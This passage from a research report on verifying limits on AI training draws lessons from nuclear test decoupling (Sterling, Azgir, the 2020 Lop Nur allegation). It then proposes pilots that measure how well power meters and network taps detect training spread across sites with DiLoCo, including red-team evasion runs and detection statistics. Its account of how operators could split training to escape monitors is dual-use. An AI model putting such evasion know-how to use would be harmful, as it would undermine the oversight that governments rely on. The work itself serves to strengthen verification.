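Researchers arrived at all three of these values of D at different times. The figure of 300 appears in *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*. It came from comparing a calculated explosion in a salt cavity with a real one in tuff, a volcanic rock, so it also reflects the difference between the two rocks. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Cavities* gives a theoretical prediction of 132 and describes an attempt to check it with chemical explosives. In the winter of 1959–60, researchers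 set off pairs of charges in a Louisiana salt mine, one in a cavity and the other packed tightly in the salt. The charges ranged from 20 pounds to about a ton.

The first estimates from these tests, called Cowboy, were between 100 and 150 and seemed to support the theory. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, researchers later determined that chemical explosives are less efficient in a large cavity than when packed in rock. This made them an imperfect substitute for a nuclear device, and correcting for the difference lowered the estimate to about 70.

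The United States then used nuclear devices in a salt dome in Mississippi. According to the Department of Energy's *Salmon, Mississippi, Site*, the 5.3-kiloton Salmon explosion created a cavity 2,710 feet (about 830 metres) underground on 22 October 1964, and a 380-ton device, Sterling, exploded while suspended in that cavity on 3 December 1966. USGS's *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967) explains that the plan was to compare Sterling's seismic waves with Salmon's and with those from a chemical explosion of about 2 tons in a nearby hole. All three explosions were in the same salt dome, so the researchers avoided the earlier problem of comparing different rocks.

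Just before Sterling, a computer calculation put D at about 125. The measured value was about 72, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), so Sterling's 380 tons produced waves like those from an ordinary explosion of about 5 tons. Muffling was a serious problem for monitors, but it was only a little more than half as effective as calculated.

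The effect also depended on frequency. When the Office of Technology Assessment scaled the results to a 1-kiloton explosion, D was about 70 at low frequencies but only about 7 at 20 cycles per second. Monitors could therefore recover much of the lost signal by recording at higher frequencies. The instruments at Salmon gave no reliable data above 20 cycles per second, so the exact size of this advantage remained uncertain.

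The table gives the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 estimates of the smallest explosions that monitors could confidently identify in the Soviet Union.

| Evasion | Monitoring | Smallest explosion |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stations outside the country | About 1 kiloton |
| Muffling possible | Stations outside the country | About 10 kilotons |
| Muffling possible | Stations inside the country, and strict treaty rules | About 5 kilotons, with expert opinion ranging from 1 to 10 |

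For stations outside the country, allowing for evasion raised the limit tenfold, to about 10 kilotons. With a D of 70, it would have risen to 70 kilotons if cavities could be any size, but large cavities are hard to build. Monitoring has since improved, and the National Academies later concluded that an evader in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below 1 kiloton, even with full muffling, to keep the chance of detection at 10% or less.

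One nuclear test did not make the calculations reliable in other conditions. In 1976 the Soviet Union set off 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. This was more than 20 times Sterling's yield, and about twice what a cavity of that size could fully muffle. Computer models fitted to the Sterling result gave a D of 50 to 65, but distant stations measured 12 to 15. The models therefore overestimated the muffling about fourfold.

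A small pilot of distributed training could mislead in the same way. A detection rate measured with two islands and a small model may not hold for fifty islands and a frontier model. The errors could also run in either direction, whereas in the nuclear case the calculations consistently overstated how well evasion worked, so testing made the monitors' task look easier.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

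Several differences between bombs and training runs strengthen the case for testing, including the cost of experiments. The National Research Council lists only three known nuclear explosions with possibly significant decoupling. There are so few partly because governments rarely considered such experiments important enough to pay for. A small DiLoCo run needs only a few servers, so a shortage of data on distributed training would be harder to excuse.

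Uncertainty may also hinder a nuclear evader more than an AI operator. The National Research Council argues that a state relying on Sterling and computer models would have to make very cautious assumptions or give up on muffling a nuclear test. The state could not easily practise, because every rehearsal would risk detection. An AI operator can measure its own chips in private, and may come to know more about their signatures than the verifier does.

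Companies have ordinary reasons to spread training out, such as finding enough electricity, so a verifier would come across distributed training even if every operator were honest. Muffled weapons tests are different, because states have little reason to muffle a test except to hide it.

Other differences limit what a test can achieve. Rock behaves today as it did in 1966, so Sterling's result is still useful. Google DeepMind has published three main versions of DiLoCo since 2023, and a detection rate for one version may not apply to the next. A readiness claim would need a date, and someone would have to repeat the test when training methods changed. Seismic waves also cross borders, while most training detectors need equipment at the data centre, so even a very good test result would be of little use to a verifier who wasn't allowed to install it.

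### Relying on other checks

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They argue that any one layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. If so, a detector's weakness against distributed training might not undermine verification, because the verifier could rely on other layers.

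This is a sensible way to judge a whole verification system, but its designers need to know how large the weakness is. Suppose a detector misses 60% of runs divided into islands, and whistleblowers fail to report 30% of all such runs. If these failures are independent, 18% of the runs escape both. If the detector misses every run that the whistleblowers fail to report, 30% escape both. Without a test, nobody knows the detector's miss rate or how far the failures overlap.

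Distributed training could increase the overlap, because any part of a run at an undeclared site escapes the sensors, the network taps and the routine inspections all at once. Baker and colleagues also expect that operators will probably find ways around the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress, and they recommend pilots and red teaming to speed up that progress. They consider whistleblower programmes closer to ready, but can't say how effective they would be. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about access and think physical inspections can often replace technical methods that don't exist yet. Inspectors still need to know which sites to visit.

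Other evidence did help nuclear monitors. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions satellites, air sampling, intercepted communications, defectors and on-site inspections. But a verifier must be able to use such checks when a dispute arises, and a recent case shows that this isn't guaranteed.

In February 2026, a US official accused China of using decoupling to hide a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reports that China called the claim "groundless". The CTBTO (2026), which monitors the test-ban treaty, said its stations had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the roughly 500-tonne level at which its network can identify a nuclear explosion, so the data could not establish their cause. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at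 Lop Nur*, found no sign of a test but judged the public evidence inconclusive.

The treaty provides for further checks in disputes of this kind, but nobody can use them until nine more countries ratify it and it enters into force. An AI agreement could have the same problem if its designers relied on inspections to make up for a weak detector and the inspections never became available.

### Starting with simple pilots

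Requiring every pilot to test distributed training would be a mistake. Some pilots have narrower aims, such as finding out whether a network tap loses data, and the training method has little effect on the answer. A small team that had to arrange several sites before it began might never build anything. Failures are also easier to explain in a simple set-up. If a detector can't recognise ordinary training on one machine, splitting the training across groups of machines will only make it harder to find out why. Nuclear researchers also started small, with 20 pounds of explosive.

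Even a simple pilot can include low-communication training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo on their two machines, and estimate that a basic software monitor takes only a couple of person-weeks to deploy. They also write that their implementation is not fit for real use and that the next steps should be more representative hardware and basic red teaming.

The table shows which claims a pilot's builders could make without testing spread-out training.

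| Claim | Does it need a test of spread-out training? |
|---|---|
| A network tap records all the data that enters and leaves one rack | No |
| A sensor recognises ordinary training on one model of chip | No |
| A power meter recognises ordinary training in a large cluster | No, but it needs measurements at a large cluster |
| A detector recognises training at any declared site | Yes, including several islands in one building |
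| A method can enforce a compute threshold on frontier training | Yes, including a way to add up the computation at several sites |

Governments may want an agreement before anyone has finished these tests, and they could reasonably sign one. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a complete ban on nuclear tests would always leave some explosions too small to detect, and that a government could still consider the ban adequately verifiable if its benefits outweighed the harm from undetected violations. Governments that want to limit AI training could make the same judgement, but they need to know that the detection rate for distributed training is unmeasured, and a claim of frontier-scale readiness would hide that.

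## What a pilot of distributed training would measure

A pilot of distributed training has to measure how a detector's results change when an operator spreads out a run, and whether the verifier can recognise the pieces as one run. Nobody appears to have published a design for such a pilot. The gaps in the existing tests suggest four steps, and a small team could take the first in a single building.

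### Four steps

| Step | Set-up | Claim that good results would support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Islands in one building, with slowed links between them | The detector recognises low-communication training on these chips, at the tested delays and bandwidths |
| 2 | Two real sites under one operator | Detection still works with separate power supplies and a real long-distance link, and the verifier can tell whether two sites share a run |
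| 3 | Several sites in different jurisdictions | Verifiers can install equipment, combine records and agree on a finding across borders |
| 4 | Hardware with many owners | The method works when no single operator has all the records and participants come and go |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin have already done part of the first step for network traffic, using two machines. For power, the first step can test whether the combined swing on the building's meter shrinks as predicted when the islands' rhythms drift apart. The predicted swing is about 71% of its size when the islands are in step with two islands, 50% with four and 35% with eight. The team would need a meter on each island as well as one on the building, and could use the same recordings to measure how much training steps vary in length.

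At the second step, the verifier also has to determine whether the two sites are part of the same training run. The operator should sometimes train one model across both sites and sometimes train two unrelated models with the same software. Without the unrelated runs, a verifier who always answered "one run" would get a perfect score.

The third step has a nuclear precedent in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, which Amodo Design names as an inspiration for AI verification. American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Two governments could similarly let each other's verifiers bring meters to a data centre during a training run whose size both sides already knew.

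The fourth step matters mainly for agreements with low thresholds, because internet training is still far from the frontier. Existing internet projects train openly, so one of them might agree to take part in a pilot. Participants may change during such a run, as they may in a run under a single operator. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* includes experiments that added spare chips at other locations. A verifier therefore has to establish when each site took part to estimate total computation correctly.

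Not every agreement needs all four steps. A regulator who wants to check one company's data centres at home could stop after the second.

### Separating distance from synchronisation

A pilot that moves from ordinary training in one building directly to DiLoCo at two sites changes both the training method and the number of sites. Testing all four combinations, with the same chips, model and number of islands in each, would separate their effects. Suppose the detection rates from power meters were as follows (the numbers are invented).

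| | Synchronise every step | Synchronise every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One building, one meter | 98% | 60% |
| Two sites, one meter each | 97% | 95% |

A team that tested only the top left and bottom right cells would miss the 40% of runs that escape detection when islands share a building. It would find a drop of three points and might conclude that spreading training out hardly matters. This pattern is plausible because the islands' rhythms can partly cancel when one meter measures them together.

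Ordinary training at two sites is the hardest combination to arrange because it needs a fast link. A small model makes it practical: at two bytes per number, one gradient of a one-billion-parameter model is 16 gigabits, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry in 0.16 seconds.

The team should also vary delay and bandwidth separately. *Taming Latency and Bandwidth* (2025) measured how fast four machines trained GPT-2, an early language model, under different combinations of the two. A verification pilot could use a similar grid and record the detection rate for each combination.

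### What should run on the chips

Most of the recording time should go to permitted work, because that is what a verifier will usually be watching. This work should include inference for real users, with busy and quiet hours, and the loading of new models. The recordings should cover several days, because a detector's results can change from one day to the next. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the detector flagged 0.1% of the windows from an idle chip on one day and 9% the next.

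An agreement may also permit small training runs. Kimpson and colleagues note that their tracker would also find the rhythms of permitted jobs, and that a verifier would need energy measurements to tell how large each job is. A pilot should therefore vary the share of permitted training and count any alarm it causes as a false alarm, even though the detector correctly detected training.

Known training serves as a positive control, a check that the monitor still works. In the H200 experiment, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of the known training, which revealed that it had silently failed. With a different fault, the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training but missed one hidden run completely. The controls in a distributed pilot should include training in islands, run at times that the people watching the monitor do not know in advance.

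An independent team should then try to avoid detection, under rules like those at Lucid Computing's testbed. The pilot should report a separate detection rate for this team's runs. An undetected run should count as an evasion only if it produced a working model. The team should also report how much extra computation it needed, since an evasion that doubles the computation required for training is less serious than one that adds none.

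### Defining the outcomes

| Outcome | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Detection | Share of forbidden runs that raise an alarm, for each site and each layout |
| False alarms | Alarms per site per day when nothing forbidden is running |
| Delay | Time from the start of training to the alarm, and the share of the run completed by then |
| Linking | Share of the run's sites that the verifier identifies, and share of the identified sites that really belong to the run |
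| Total computation | (estimate − true total) / true total |

In a 90-day run, about 0.3% of the work is done if an alarm comes after six hours, and about 8% if it comes after a week. Average delay can mislead if it leaves out runs that never raise an alarm, so it is better to report the share of runs caught by fixed times. For the disguise that Kimpson and colleagues always caught within six hours, that share was 68% after one hour and 95% after three.

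Linking needs two figures because a verifier can miss sites that belong to a run and can name sites that don't. Suppose 20 equal sites share a run, and the verifier names 18 sites, of which 15 are correct. It has found 75% of the run, and 83% of the sites it named are correct. The estimated total can be nearly right even when the linking is poor. Here it would be only 10% too low if the verifier measured each named site perfectly, because the three wrong sites partly make up for the five missing ones.

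Errors in measuring each site may partly cancel when the sites are added together. If 20 equal sites each have an independent error of about 10%, the error in their total is about 10% / √20, or 2.2%. But if the method overestimates every site by 10%, perhaps because of a mistake about the model of chip they use, the total is also 10% too high. Only a pilot with several sites can distinguish these cases.

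### From one site to twenty

Suppose a detector has a 90% chance of catching training at each of 20 sites, and its results at different sites are independent.

Chance of catching at least one site: 1 − 0.1^20, or almost exactly 100%

Chance of catching all of them: 0.9^20 ≈ 12%

How much this matters depends on the rule. Under a ban on all training, the verifier needs to find only one site. In the earlier 20-site example, it needed at least seven to prove that the run had crossed California's threshold. A detector with a 90% detection rate would almost certainly find at least seven, while one with a 40% rate would almost certainly find at least one but would find seven or more only 75% of the time. The verifier would then have to link those sites to the same run.

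False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a compliant site has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each test, the chance of at least one among 20 sites is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

If each site is tested once a day for 90 days, the verifier should expect about 18 false alarms. Investigating only when two or more sites raise an alarm on the same day would reduce the daily chance of investigating a false alarm from 18% to 1.7%.

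All these figures assume that results at different sites are independent, which is doubtful when the sites share a run. They probably use the same software and model, so a detector that fails at one site may fail at all of them. In the extreme case, it catches every site in 90% of runs and none in the other 10%. The chance of finding at least one site is then 90%, instead of the nearly 100% that independence would give. False alarms could also coincide, for example if a software update changed the power draw at every site on the same day. A pilot should therefore report how often errors coincide across sites, as well as the error rates for each site.

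### How many runs are enough

A perfect record in a small test is weaker evidence than it seems. If m is the true miss rate, the chance of no misses in n independent runs is (1 − m)^n. The largest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a team tests 30 runs and the detector catches all of them, the upper limit on its miss rate, m, is about 9.5%. The team could then claim only that the detector probably misses fewer than about one run in ten. If the detector misses one of the 30, the limit rises to about 15%.

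| Miss rate to rule out | Independent runs needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers apply to each layout separately. If 15 of the 30 runs were ordinary training and 15 used islands, the result for islands alone would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 18%.

A similar rule applies to false alarms. If no alarm occurs in T days of permitted work, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 / T per day. To support a claim of no more than one false alarm per site per month, a team would need about 90 site-days without a false alarm. Twenty sites could reach that total in less than a week, but a test that short would not include monthly maintenance or a change of season.

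### Why windows from one run do not count as separate runs

The 288 five-minute windows in a day's recording of a run tend to succeed or fail together, because the run keeps the same model, hardware and step length all day. They therefore don't amount to 288 independent tests. Kimpson and colleagues state that their own windows "are not independent draws". Under one disguise, their tracker flagged almost every window of some simulated runs but only 8–20% of the windows of others.

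A team that happened to record one of the easy runs would have 288 detections and no misses. Using the formula above, it could conclude that the miss rate was below about 1%, even though the detector would miss more than 80% of windows on some of the other runs.

Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of independent observations:

effective number = total windows / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

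Here k is the number of windows in each run and ρ is the correlation between windows from the same run. Thirty one-day runs contain 8,640 windows, but these are equivalent to only about 60 independent windows if ρ is 0.5, and to 30, the number of runs, if ρ is 1.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* estimates uncertainty by resampling, which means drawing repeatedly from the data. Kimpson draws whole runs when there are three or more. When there is only one, he draws one-minute blocks, which keeps neighbouring windows together but cannot show how another run would differ.

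Even 30 separate runs on the same two servers provide only one sample of the hardware, so the results support conclusions only about those servers. Drawing conclusions about sites in general would require runs at several sites.

### What slowed links can reproduce

Researchers can imitate training across several data centres inside one by limiting the bandwidth between chips. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *GeoMesh*, using four chips. They limited the connections to between 580 and 940 megabits per second, matching the bandwidth they had measured between cloud regions in South Africa, Brazil and Europe. With DiLoCo, the chips spent an average of 66% of their time on synchronisation. A power sensor would probably detect pauses that long, so a slow link may change a chip's power signature as well as the network traffic.

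Shin and colleagues reproduced bandwidth but not delay, lost data or changes in bandwidth during a run. Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026) reproduced delay in *ScaleAcross*. They built two virtual data centres out of software containers, with a slightly varying round-trip delay of 22 milliseconds between them, and trained a model with 82 million parameters. Each batch took 5 to 11 seconds when the workers exchanged gradients directly. When they cut a connection, the network took about 180 seconds to recover with standard settings and 0.11 seconds with faster failure detection. A verification pilot should include such failures, because a three-minute wait could interrupt the rhythm of power use or look like the end of a run.

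The simplest emulators delay each message by a fixed time. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) warns that a fixed delay leaves out irregular delays and "slow start", the period in which a new connection gradually increases its speed. Slow start could matter for DiLoCo, which may send a large burst after a long idle period.

No emulator gives islands separate power systems. Islands in one building share a grid connection and often a cooling system, so a voltage dip or a hot afternoon affects all of their meters. A verifier might unknowingly use these shared disturbances to link the islands, and the method would then fail at real sites. Linking islands in the first step should therefore not count as evidence that a verifier can link distant sites.

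A pilot also needs real sites to test problems of ownership and inspection. In a laboratory, one team installs every sensor and can correct its mistakes the same day. Twenty sites may differ in equipment and staff, and some owners may refuse access to certain rooms. An exercise with a volunteer playing a reluctant owner would show little about how often real owners refuse or how long disputes take.

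### Finding the hardware

Academic researchers can already get much of the network they would need for a two-site test from FABRIC, a research network funded by the US National Science Foundation. Ruth, in *FABRIC*, describes 33 sites, some outside the United States, connected by dedicated optical links of at least 100 gigabits per second. Slides from FABRIC (2023) describe the network as free and list GPS-based timing, which would help a verifier compare when two sites pause.

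The chips are less suitable. The RTX 6000, T4 and A30 listed in a FABRIC overview (2023) are modest compared with those used in frontier training. Connections to other facilities help. According to FABRIC's *Making the Network Part of the Experiment* (2026), researchers can now use the network to link chips at several sites of Chameleon, an academic cloud. ACCESS, a US programme that gives researchers computing time, says several FABRIC nodes are at supercomputing centres, so experiments can include larger machines. Researchers would still need permission to attach power sensors, and ordinary users of a shared facility are unlikely to have it.

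Computing time for the first step looks affordable. The power measurements by Vercellino and colleagues used 16 servers with four H100s each, enough for eight islands of two servers. Thirty one-day runs of ordinary training and thirty of DiLoCo would take two months and

64 chips × 24 hours × 60 runs ≈ 92,000 chip-hours

At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the runs would cost about $280,000. Ruling out a 1% miss rate instead of 10% would take about ten times as many runs and cost nearly $3 million. Shorter runs would cost less but would not test detection over a full day.

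The later steps are harder to price. Inam and colleagues call real multi-site infrastructure expensive and complex to operate but give no figures, and there seems to be no published budget for a multi-site verification pilot. Step 2 could split the same number of chips between two sites, so most of the extra cost would be the link, the second set of meters and the staff. By step 3, legal agreements and access for foreign inspectors may take longer to arrange than the hardware.
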